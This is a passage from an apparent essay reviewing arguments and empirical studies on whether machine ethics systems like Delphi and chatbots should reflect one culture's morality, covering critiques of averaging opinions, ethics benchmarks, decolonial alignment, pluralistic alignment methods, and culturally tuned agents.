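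This argument is not about cultural specificity either, because a machine like Delphi would still turn a forecast of people's opinions into an instruction if the world had only one culture. But the domination argument relies on the claim that such machines give instructions, because a machine that only reported opinions could hardly impose a morality on anyone.

### Averages and debate

Talat and colleagues use an old story to explain why averaging opinions fails in ethics. Visitors to a contest guessed the weight of an ox, and the average of their guesses came very close to the true weight. The ox had a single weight that anyone could check on a scale, but ethics has no equivalent check, and the average opinion often just reflects the status quo. In some parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, so a model trained on an accurate sample of opinion there could learn them. They also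 quote John Stuart Mill's remark that the universal belief of one age can become "so palpable an absurdity" to the next, and give the justification of slavery as an example.

They argue that moral views form through debate and dissent. Slavery ended and gay people gained acceptance partly because some people disagreed with the majority and kept arguing. A model trained on opinions collected at one moment leaves that process out. They call the result "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to take part or answer back. Nobody is answerable for the model's verdicts either. A crowdworker who calls an act wrong can defend or withdraw that judgment, but a model that combines many workers' answers produces verdicts that none of them gave or knows about.

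Developers can retrain a model when opinion changes, and the data will include some dissenters. That helps, but the model would still only follow debates that people had already had. If many people took their moral opinions from the model, the next round of data would also reflect its earlier outputs. Current chatbots meet this objection better than Delphi did, because a user can disagree and get a reasoned reply. Talat and colleagues would deny that this is debate, because they hold that language models lack the agency debate requires.

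A more promising reply is that people can set up procedures outside the machine for contesting its decisions. Talat and colleagues mention that European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, but they fear that a moral prediction inside an autonomous system would be hard to find, let alone dispute. Published criteria, human review and a right of appeal would all reduce that difficulty, so it looks like a practical problem.

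Their doubt about diversity is harder to dismiss, because it threatens the most obvious remedy for cultural bias. In 2021 Delphi's builders presented the diversity of the judgments in their data as a strength. It is a strength in a descriptive project, since anyone who surveys moral opinion expects to find conflict. But Talat and colleagues argue that a model meant to say what is right cannot accept conflicting judgments together, and that wanting diverse judgments for such a model amounts to wanting an ideal ethics that contradicts itself. A team that adds Nigerian and Indonesian judgments to an American dataset faces this problem. The result may be a figure like the 0.55 in the earlier two-group example, which was neither group's opinion.

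But conflicting inputs need not produce a contradictory output. A court hears witnesses who contradict one another and reaches a single verdict. A good judge, however, weighs the witnesses' reasons, while training on the cross-entropy loss in effect counts the examples on each side. The doubt is therefore a good objection to counting examples, but not to using diverse views. A method that used a wide range of views to find considerations one group had missed would avoid the objection, at least in theory. A model could also keep the views separate and report who holds each, which is consistent but gives up the aim of a single morality.

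Opponents of slavery often belonged to the society that practised it, and people who share a culture still disagree about euthanasia. The case against averaging and the doubt about diversity would therefore both apply in a world with one culture, unless everyone in it agreed. Having many cultures probably makes the problem worse by widening the disagreement, but it doesn't create the problem. One claim by Talat and colleagues does depend on culture. They say that one population's judgments are unlikely to transfer readily to another. But this is a prediction about error, and if true, it is a reason to collect local data.

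### No standard to score against

If everybody gave the same answer to every moral question, an ethics test for machines would be easy to write, but it might still fail to measure ethics. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022 draft, revised and published in 2025) that no test can measure ethics in machines.

A benchmark is a dataset and a rule for scoring a model against it. The score is meaningful only if the dataset contains correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that in ethics this requires that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute both. Emotivists think moral claims express feelings and are neither true nor false, and error theorists think all moral claims are false because there are no objective values. A researcher who calls a model ethical because of its score has taken a side in this dispute,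 usually without noticing. LaCroix and Luccioni called the question of how ethical a system's decisions are "incoherent" in their 2022 draft, and softened this to "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)" in the published version.

They imagine a company that trains a driverless car on the Moral Machine data, tests it against the same data, and advertises it as more ethical than a competitor's car. The company has measured only how closely the car's choices match those of the people who answered the survey. Delphi's accuracy score has the same limitation. Moral dilemmas are especially bad test material, because philosophers design them to have no right answer. Most people would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although either act would kill one person and save five. The pair is useful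 because it brings out a conflict between counting deaths and respecting duties, which a test that marks one answer as correct would hide.

One might object that a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from zebras although unicorns don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that pictures of unicorns do exist and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. The moral equivalent would be a benchmark of social conventions. They accept that researchers could perhaps build one, but it would measure a stand-in for ethics. They therefore want researchers to talk about "values" instead, because values always belong to somebody, so researchers who use the word have to say whose values they mean.

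The advice is sensible, but the argument does not justify the conclusion that a benchmark is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni show that researchers can't take moral facts for granted, but such facts may still exist. They say a benchmark would fail even if they did, because no dataset can cover every situation and the rare ones may be the most dangerous. Driving tests have the same limits and are still worth having. LaCroix and Luccioni also accept that rival moral theories often prescribe the same action. A test limited to such cases could not rank the best models, but it could catch a model that rated torture for fun as acceptable. An error theorist would say that this test, too, measures only agreement, but the result would still be useful to a hospital choosing between two machines.

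Whether or not the argument succeeds, it doesn't depend on there being more than one culture. Disagreement between cultures may be evidence against moral facts, but that is a separate claim. LaCroix and Luccioni bring up culture when they warn that researchers with similar backgrounds tend to notice only the conventions familiar to them. They recommend a practical remedy, greater diversity among researchers.

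### One culture's morality as everyone's

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, makes the charge of domination in detail. Colonialism is one country's control and exploitation of another, and scholars use "coloniality" for the domination that remains after formal rule ends, including domination over what counts as knowledge. Varshney recounts how colonial rule changed the moral beliefs of colonised peoples. One account he quotes describes colonisers in Africa displacing communal norms. Another holds that colonisation led Hindus to see their own moral philosophy as religion, while Western philosophy became the rational default. *Algorithmic Coloniality and the Case for Relational Pluriversal Alignment* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which people treat European knowledge as universal and other knowledge as local.

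Varshney believes that AI companies repeat this history when they treat their own Western ethics as universally correct and allow no moral variety. He calls this moral absolutism. Anyone who builds an application on a closed model, one whose inner workings the provider keeps private, must accept whatever "commandments" the provider has put in.

His argument has roughly four premises: a learned ethics carries the values of its source; a few companies supply machines to people across the world; those machines present their verdicts as simply ethical, not as the view of a particular group; and it is wrong to displace a people's moral standards without giving them a say. If all four are true, the wrong goes beyond the kind of factual error that Delphi made about Sri Lanka, because a model could describe Sri Lankans' views accurately and still give verdicts that override them.

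Delphi's builders partly answer this objection by turning to ordinary people to avoid imposing their own values. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues accept that complete neutrality may be impossible, but cite findings that people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. For someone in Lagos, however, a standard set by American crowdworkers differs little from one set by American philosophers.

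A stronger reply distinguishes influence from domination. Books and films have long carried moral ideas across borders, and campaigners against slavery did so on purpose. Changing people's moral views isn't wrong in itself, but it becomes domination when they can't refuse, have no alternative, or don't know that they are getting one group's view. There is fairly good evidence that current models lean towards the views of rich Western populations, but it doesn't show that any people has lost its moral tradition because of them. Varshney's historical cases involved governments that ruled the people whose beliefs they changed. An AI company has much less power over any one user, though it may reach more people than a colonial government did.

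Varshney thinks the fault can be corrected. He recommends open models, which communities can adapt, along with openness to society and to the traditions that colonial powers excluded. His example is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made for East Africa by further training Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens, or word fragments, of Swahili. He also draws on the Hindu concept of *viśeṣa-dharma*, notions of right and wrong particular to a context. These are all improvements in data, method or oversight, so on his account the problem is practical, though very large.

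This is the only one of the five arguments that fails in a world with one culture, because nobody there could impose a foreign morality, although one group could still dominate another. *Value Alignment in the Global South* discusses Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. It argues that entrenched hierarchies affect even their ability to express their own values. A model built in India from Indian data could therefore impose the norms of higher castes on Dalits. An April 2016 essay in Slate made a similar point about the United States, asking how one machine could share the values of both Donald Trump's supporters and Bernie Sanders's.

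A critic would need cases that neither labels nor local models could fix to turn domination into an objection in principle. The most likely cases are those in which a machine must give one answer to people from several cultures. Suppose a hospital in a culturally mixed city uses software to decide who gets a donated kidney, and the patients' families disagree about whether age should count. The hospital can't give each family its own rule. Some families will have to accept a standard drawn from other people's judgments, and the data cannot show that this standard is right. People who share a culture could disagree in the same way, but when the disagreement is between cultures, the same group may lose every time and may not see the reasons it is given as good reasons.

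A human transplant committee faces the same difficulty, yet people can often accept its rule if they can see it, argue about it and appeal. A critic who thinks safeguards like these could never make the software acceptable has to explain how the software differs from the committee. Talat and colleagues would say that the committee's members can answer for their decision and a machine cannot. That may be a good reason to keep the committee, but it would apply equally in a city where everyone shared one culture.

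## The view that it is a practical problem

The members of a transplant committee absorbed ideas of fairness from the people they grew up among before they could question those ideas. Few patients would say that this disqualifies the committee, but they would want to know whether its members can take in an argument that was not part of their upbringing, and whether anyone can correct them when they go wrong. People who regard cultural specificity as a practical problem ask the same two questions about machines.

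People sometimes criticise the culture that taught them. Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in Charleston, South Carolina, and in 1836 she published an appeal urging Christian women in the South to work against slavery. Her arguments came largely from the Bible, which the slaveholders around her also read. A culture includes dissenters, and principles that most of its members apply inconsistently, and someone raised in it can use both to criticise it. If learning morality from a culture were enough to disqualify a learner, it would disqualify every human too.

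The comparison between training and upbringing is weaker when it comes to how the learner changes. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, considers how to teach a child that hitting a brother with a bat is wrong. A parent who wants the child to understand why starts not with that verdict but with something the child already accepts, that people matter. The parent then explains that harming someone conflicts with this, and only then points out that a bat does harm. The child now has a reason that also applies to other weapons and other people. Delphi learned mostly from verdicts, so comparing its training to an upbringing makes the training look better than it was. Current chatbots have learned from text that contains reasons, including those of people who rejected their own society's customs, but it is disputed whether they can use a reason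 as the child does.

### One adviser for hundreds of millions

A popular chatbot gives the same slant to hundreds of millions of people, while a narrow-minded uncle misleads only one family. Critics add that people can't argue with a machine or hold it accountable the way they could an uncle.

Scale matters partly because it reduces variety. Someone who doubts one relative's advice can ask another, who probably has different prejudices, but chatbots offer less choice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, put the same everyday requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values over traditional ones, and towards self-expression over security. The lean was weaker in other languages, and some models moved the other way in Hindi, but an English speaker would seldom have found different values by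 trying a second chatbot. Small error rates also become serious at this scale. An error that affects one per cent of 300 million users affects three million people, and if errors follow culture, they will often affect the same people each time.

The complaint about argument is partly right. A user may get a chatbot to back down, but the next user will usually get the original answer, whereas an uncle who has been persuaded may stay persuaded. However, a developer can correct a chatbot's answer for all its users at once, while uncles have to be persuaded one at a time. The developer is also the party to hold to account. Where the law makes that hard, the fault lies in oversight, and improving oversight is one of the remedies that the practical view allows.

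The reply from scale therefore raises the standard a machine must meet, but does not show that no machine could meet it. The level of error has to be acceptable for the worst-served group, because an average over hundreds of millions of people can hide a high error rate in an entire country. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, go further and question the attempt to give everybody one set of values, which would require a way to bring in the whole diversity of human culture. They know of none. They propose that developers fit models to narrower audiences, sometimes to a single user. In their example, a mental health counselling system would stress family and community in China and individual therapy in the United States. This approach would limit how many people any one set of values affects, but it would not help the hospital that needs one rule for all its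 kidney patients.

The practical view can be tested. If it is right, the gap between a model's values and those of the people it serves should shrink as developers work harder to close it, and should stay small for people and questions the remedy was not designed for. The view would be wrong if each correction only moved the choice of values to another part of the process.

### Asking more people

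Collecting judgments from more kinds of people, the obvious remedy, achieves little if they all have to choose among the same few answers. Raters usually see several answers from a model and pick one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some raters would like a reply that appeals to faith and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, no rater from any country can express a preference for a religious one.

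Zhang and colleagues investigated how often this happens by having the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers prepared to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the models' usual English answers covered the preferences of only 41 per cent of participants. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from one model, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer.

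The researchers' fix was simply to tell a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with an answer stressing security rose from 30 to 53 per cent. They then trained models towards particular values. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance, but with the varied sets they won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers for this test and judged the results, so the test shows that varied answers make a preference learnable but doesn't show that any human was better served. The team later built the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries.

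Data from five countries leaves out most of the world, and hiring raters in every country is expensive. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) instead used the Integrated Values Survey, which holds the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's survey answers into realistic requests for advice. Each request came with a reply that fitted the person's values and a contrasting one. The full set has about 500,000 examples.

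The team then trained copies of a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one each for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study that scored societies on nine dimensions, such as how far people accept hierarchy. Training reduced the average distance from the country's actual scores by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, too little to rule out chance.

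People also noticed the difference. In a blind comparison, 104 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's answer over the original model's with a probability of 0.66, although the result for Brazil alone, 0.58, could be due to chance. However, the evaluators saw only dilemmas from a set of 36 on which the two models' scores differed most, and the researchers did not ask them which answer was better advice.

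These results support the practical view because the gap shrank on a test drawn from a different study, though even for India 72 per cent of the original error remained. The five trained models also differed from one another much less than the five countries do, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from a shift that all five models shared, rather than from learning how countries such as Japan and Zimbabwe differ. Another training method kept 30 per cent of the variation, so at least part of the loss is due to the method rather than the data.

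Both the training and the test targeted country averages, which may describe few of a country's citizens. A developer could target smaller groups, but survey samples soon include too few of their members to estimate their views precisely. On a question that divides opinion evenly, a random sample of 100 people gives a country's view to within about 10 percentage points. A community that makes up 5 per cent of the population would contribute about five of those people, giving a margin of about 44 points for its view. The full survey typically interviews at least 1,200 people per country, which would include about 60 from that community, and the margin would still be about 13 points.

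Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works in this area and discuss supplementing scarce data from a small group with data from other groups. This makes the estimate for the small group more stable, but it requires assuming in advance how similar the groups are. Collecting more data from small communities would be better, but the work is slow and costly, which is a practical problem.

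### Telling the model whose values to use

A developer can condition a model on a culture without new training by telling it to answer as a member of that culture. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested how well this works. They recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, screened them for long-standing ties to their culture, and compared their values with those that models expressed when answering as members of the same culture. Naming the culture brought the models closer to the participants, but a random subset of the participants was still a much better guide to the whole group than any model.

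The remaining errors were systematic. The imitated people varied less than the real ones. They resembled adults under 45 more than older adults, and in Singapore they resembled the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more than smaller ones such as the Eurasians. Their answers were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. A model that answers this way has learned what members of a culture think their culture values, which is close to a stereotype.

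More elaborate methods change the model itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, argue that a model trained on conflicting values drifts towards an average that suits nobody, because the lessons from different groups interfere with each other. They kept the original model fixed and added eight small trainable modules, called adapters. Their system turns a user's details into a sentence such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", then uses that sentence and the question to select two of the eight adapters. People with similar values end up sharing adapters, while people who disagree mostly train different ones.

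The test was to predict people's multiple-choice answers to the World Values Survey from their demographic details. The model Qwen3-8B got 31.7 per cent right without help and 34.9 per cent with a persona prompt, which asked it to answer as someone with those details. Ordinary training on the survey data raised its score to 45.5 per cent, and the adapters raised it to 50.6 per cent. Most of the gain over the persona prompt therefore came from ordinary training on real people's answers.

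Sun and colleagues also tested the system on demographic profiles kept out of training. This is a better test of the practical view, because a remedy that works only for people already in the data could never cover everyone. Accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 48.1 per cent, while five other training methods lost between 7.7 and 14.5 points. The loss was similar across nine cultural regions, at 1.7 to 2.4 points. This is probably the best single result for the practical view. However, the task was still to answer a survey, and the system needs details about each user that may be wrong, missing or inappropriate for it to have.

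A developer can avoid some of that reliance on group labels. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used 5 per cent of the available opinion data to build a profile of values for each of 22 demographic groups, then gave models the profile instead of the group's name. Accuracy in predicting the group's most common answer rose by 2.3 to 4.5 points, depending on the model. The gains are small, but a model given a profile based on members' own answers should rely less on its associations with the group's name.

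They also found that some values were hard to steer. Prompts barely changed how much weight models gave to conformity, and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to its usual level of benevolence even when told to reject it. The same instruction lowered benevolence much more in Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5. A model that cannot express somebody's values serves that person badly, but many people would be glad that a model resists instructions to stop caring about others. Making models easier to steer is therefore not always an improvement.

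Success on surveys may not lead to good advice. Yao and colleagues had participants complete a standard questionnaire on ten basic values and rank the values that mattered to them in concrete dilemmas. For any two values, the questionnaire predicted which one a person would put first in a dilemma about 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Priorities shifted with the topic. On average, people put conformity above self-direction in questions of law and rights, but self-direction well above conformity in choices about their own lives.

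This finding concerns people, not trained models. But if people's questionnaire answers are such a poor guide to what they will put first in a family quarrel, a model could predict those answers perfectly and still advise them badly. Agarwal and colleagues' results on open-ended dilemmas are some evidence against this worry, since their models had learned from survey answers. Both findings can hold, because a country's average leaning may carry over to new situations even when an individual's priorities don't.

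Collecting preferences between answers does not solve this problem either. Yao and colleagues examined conversations about values and controversial topics in PRISM, an earlier collection of human feedback. They found that users gave agreement with their values as a reason for preferring an answer in only 11.4 per cent of comments, but mentioned helpfulness in 55.7 per cent. People may choose the better-written answer over the one they agree with, and a model trained on those choices would learn to write better rather than to reflect their values.

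### Several answers instead of one

All these methods still produce one answer for each group or person. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people with different values instead of averaging those values into one set, offers alternatives. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralism, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out the main defensible positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a stated perspective, such as concern for people who have trouble walking. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the population's in proportion, so if half the residents favour expansion, half of the model's answers support it.

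The adapters and value profiles are meant to achieve steerable pluralism. For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures. Coverage is the share of the positions people hold that appear in the model's answer, and validity is the share of the positions in the answer that people hold. If residents hold four defensible positions and a model lists five, three of which match, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, but this would lower its validity.

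Zhang and colleagues' one-line instruction shows how easily a developer can widen the range of answers a model gives. It also suggests that models already have much of the ability to depart from their default views, but that it goes unused without an instruction. Measuring the gain properly is harder, because someone has to decide which positions are defensible before counting them. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, none of which looked at particular countries or subgroups. A range of answers also would not help someone like the left-handed guest, who already knows that opinions differ.

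Distributional pluralism requires that, for a question x and a group g, the model give each answer y with about the same probability as people in the group do, or P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where M stands for the model and H for the humans. Sun and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. This distance fell from 0.385 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.223 after ordinary training and to 0.188, about half the original distance, with the adapters.

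A model can closely match the answers of a whole population and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other say yes. A model that reverses these two figures still matches the overall figure of 50 per cent exactly.

Even a model that perfectly matched the distribution of opinion in a community would give strange advice. If opinion in her community divides 70 to 30 and the model reproduces this division by sampling, the woman with the mother-in-law will hear yes on some days and no on others. Such a model is useful for forecasting a survey, but someone with one decision to make would be better off seeing the percentages.

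### Checking learned norms against principles

The remedies so far make a model reflect people's views more faithfully, including their prejudices. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that if a respondent thought bribery was justifiable, or that men had more right to a job than women, their method produced examples defending that view. On average, however, the trained models' answers about gender equality hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier safety training may have limited the change, and ask whether a closer match to respondents' views would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

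Olson proposes a way for a machine to learn local norms without accepting all of them. If a machine learns only from examples, its moral beliefs are correct only by luck, because it would have learned the opposite from bad examples just as readily. Olson's remedy, called norm grounding, is to link each learned norm to a moral first principle, either directly or through another norm. When someone online says that a group of people deserves hatred, the machine can record this as evidence of what some people think, but it should not adopt the view, because the view has no link to a principle and a principle about the worth of persons forbids it. A convention, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, has no link to a principle either, so the machine follows local practice.

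Olson also describes a test, adapted from one that psychologists use with children. Researchers would train a machine on ordinary norms and then again on a set with the verdicts reversed. A well-grounded machine should revise its verdicts about conventions but not about morality. If the second set includes the verdict that people should hit others with a bat, the machine should still classify this as wrong. Delphi would very likely fail, because its training rewarded agreement with whatever verdicts it received. The paper reports no results, so norm grounding remains a proposal and the least tested of these remedies. Developers now do something related when they train chatbots on written principles, but that does not show the chatbots would pass the test.

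If it worked, norm grounding would suit the cultural problem well, since table manners could vary across cultures while a ban on cruelty stayed fixed. The difficulty is deciding which norms are conventional and which are moral. To most Americans, eating with the left hand looks like a breach of convention, but to someone who takes purity seriously it may be closer to a moral wrong, so a developer who classifies it as a convention has already favored one of these views.

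Olson takes seriously a related objection, that the first principles are only the opinions of whoever encodes them, given a higher rank. Olson answers that the principles should be extremely abstract, so that they depend less on any one society's outlook. Nearly everyone can accept a principle against harm, but Olson admits that someone still has to work out what counts as harming a person, and people from different cultures are likely to disagree about that. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes an earlier system that learned social norms from plain statements such as a teacher might make. The paper argues that moral norms need grounding in more than such evidence, but leaves open whether the grounding should come from reason, emotion or something else.

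### Which way the results point

The practical view does fairly well on the first test. Training on people's survey answers reduced the gap in the five country models and in the adapter study. Prompts were less reliable. Naming a user's country or background usually helped a little, but Agarwal and colleagues found that giving the model the country's actual scores often did not. When Sun and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B three example answers from similar people, its accuracy fell from 31.7 to 28.1 per cent. Most of the gains came from academic teams working with small models, so larger gains are probably possible. The evidence on new cases is thinner. The adapters worked well for unfamiliar people, and PLURAL's benefits carried over to a different set of dilemmas, but nobody in these studies tracked what happened to users who took a model's advice. The gap also remains substantial. Half of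 the adapters' predictions were wrong, although some of those errors are unavoidable because people with identical profiles often disagree.

In each case, the choice of values moved elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues chose which differences in values the candidate answers in their experiments should cover. Agarwal and colleagues kept 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, judging that the others did not concern how people ought to act. With the adapters, whoever fills in the user's profile makes the choice, and with norm grounding, whoever writes the principles makes it.

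That refutes the practical view only if the choice is as hard to defend in its new place as it was before, and often it is easier to defend. Delphi's mixture of values came from a labour market that was convenient, whereas Agarwal and colleagues published their criteria, so a critic who dislikes those criteria can run the same procedure with different ones. But some choices remain that no amount of data would settle. With enough effort, a developer could probably train a model to match a given country's views on whether men have more right to a job than women, but the developer would still have to decide whether the model should repeat those views to a woman looking for work.

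## The view that a machine should learn the morality of the place where it works

Some researchers see nothing wrong with cultural specificity, which critics call a defect in principle and some engineers are trying to reduce. These researchers think a machine that works in Jaipur ought to follow the norms of Jaipur, and that Delphi's answer about the left hand was a mistake only because it applied American manners to a meal in another culture.

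### Riedl's case for enculturation

Riedl, one of Quixote's designers, calls the process "machine enculturation". He means instilling norms, customs, values and etiquette in a computer so that it relates to people more easily and avoids harming them or disrupting their social life. Since nobody could write a user manual for humanity that engineers could scan in, he proposes using the fiction that each culture has produced, in which characters act on local values in settings from a restaurant to the end of the world. A writer can also describe what a character is thinking, which a recording of behaviour doesn't show.

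Riedl admits that stories are awkward teaching material. Writers leave out what their readers already know, and they prefer unusual events, so a machine that read only news reports of bank robberies would never learn how most robberies go. To teach ordinary conduct, he suggests children's books about things like a visit to the doctor, or plain stories that researchers commission from crowdworkers.

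Riedl also has a reason to prefer local learning to general rules. According to the National Academies' *Session 8*, a summary of a talk he gave, he argued that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would not keep people safe because they never define "harm", which might be physical, psychological or both. What counts as an insult or humiliation varies a good deal from place to place, so a machine would need local knowledge even to apply a rule against harm. Riedl added that social conventions reduce conflict between people, and he concluded that different cultures will need different agents.

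### Norms without a common goal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, make a more ambitious argument. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* tries to explain how people know what behaviour a situation calls for. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent, and a sanction as anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, including gossip. A behaviour becomes a norm when a whole society, including strangers, conventionally approves of it or disapproves of the alternative.

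They also give a test for whether someone is following a convention. Suppose a person with memories m responds to a situation o with the action a. Now replace every memory of a in that situation with a memory of some other action, which gives the altered memories m′. In slightly simplified notation, the person is sensitive to convention if

p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

and if the substituted action has become more likely than the old one. In their example, someone whose memories of "hello" all turned into memories of "duck duck duck" would start greeting people with "duck duck duck". The test for sanctions is similar. If adding disapproval to a person's memories of an action makes the action less likely, the person is sensitive to sanctions.

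On this account, norms are arbitrary in that a group could have settled on different ones, but this does not make them trivial. Leibo and colleagues mention religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross.

If norms work like this, engineers have no reason to expect a single goal behind them. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, which they present as their own opinion and not DeepMind's, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) contrast their view with a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He proposed that a superintelligent machine should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further in one another's company. That proposal treats moral disagreement as a kind of mistake.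 Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep those disagreements from turning violent. They compare the belief in eventual agreement to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Geometers who drop the postulate still get a consistent geometry, and Leibo and colleagues try to work out an approach to AI safety that drops the belief.

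Proponents of this view recommend many specialised systems, with each community shaping the ones it uses. A single system for everyone has to suit the least forgiving setting it might be used in, so it ends up talking like a corporate customer service representative. They also doubt that a neutral minimum code is possible. People feel a breach of a purely local rule as strongly as a breach of a widely shared one, and cannot easily tell the two kinds apart, so anyone who drafts a minimum code will probably include some local rules by accident.

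Persistent disagreement is a good reason not to plan on everyone agreeing, but it doesn't show that all the parties are equally right. The argument doesn't need them to be, so someone can accept it without being a relativist. But Kim and colleagues showed that "a machine here should do this" does not follow from "people here approve of this", so the argument needs a premise that connects the two. Leibo and colleagues offer one that most people would accept, that machines should help people live together and flourish. However, this premise supports following local norms only where they help people live together, and Leibo and colleagues accept that some norms do the opposite.

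### Learning generosity from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to build machines that pick up a group's values by watching its members, as a child does. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, told the University of Washington that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'".

The team recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which chefs make onion soup. A soup took three onions and earned ten points, and each round lasted 60 seconds. The participant's onions were close to the stove. The chef in the next kitchen had much further to walk, and asked for help whenever it passed the counter between the two kitchens empty-handed. This chef was a bot, but the participants did not know that. Leaving an onion on the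 counter helped the other chef but took up some of the participant's time. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it, while the inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. The team cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each running from the moment a player picked up an onion to the moment the player put it down. In 476 of them the onion went to the other chef. They described each moment of play with 18 numbers, covering such things as the chef's position relative to the stove and whether the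 other chef had an onion, and a small neural network converted these numbers into a reward. A program worked out how a chef would play to earn the most reward, compared that with how people had played, and corrected the network. The correction for each state of the game was

∂L/∂r = μ_D − E[μ]

where L measures how well the rewards explain the human play, r is the reward for that state, μ_D is how often the human players were in it, and E[μ] is how often the simulated chef would be. States that people reached more often than the simulated chef gained reward, and the corrections shrank to nothing as the two came to match.

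The team learned a separate reward function from each group. Both functions put a high value on having onions in one's own pot. With that value set to 1, the other chef's having an onion was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players. The researchers then tried both functions, without further training, in six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. In all six, the agent trained on Latino players valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White players did.

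The last test involved money instead of onions. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent, while both paid unpredictable expenses. The agent trained on Latino players gave more often. This outcome was almost built in, because the researchers decided by hand that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource", and they carried over the values 0.27 and 0.08. An agent that earns over three times as much reward when its neighbour has money will usually give more. Nobody had people from the two groups play the donation game, so the study can't show whether they would have behaved like the agents. Oliveira and colleagues say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned. They cite Maasai men in East Africa, who played an economic game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local tradition of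 gifts.

The agents also learned what people did rather than what they approved of. Leibo and colleagues define a norm as consisting of approval and disapproval, and players had no way to express either in the game. Sharing 0.14 onions per soup may be what people managed in a hurry, and many of them may have thought they should share more. The experiment does show that a machine can learn a difference in average behaviour between two groups and apply it in a slightly different setting. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, suggests that a company could tune a model to a culture in this way before releasing it there. That would require a much richer record of what people in the culture praise and condemn.

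The team has also softened its claim about universal ethics. The preprint of *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023) called a universal moral code for AI "difficult or even impossible" to construct, but the published abstract calls it only "challenging". Unless such a code is impossible, developers have to compare it with local learning. The onion experiment does not help with that comparison, since both groups' behaviour is compatible with a universal rule such as "help others when you would lose little by doing so".

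### What counts as a culture

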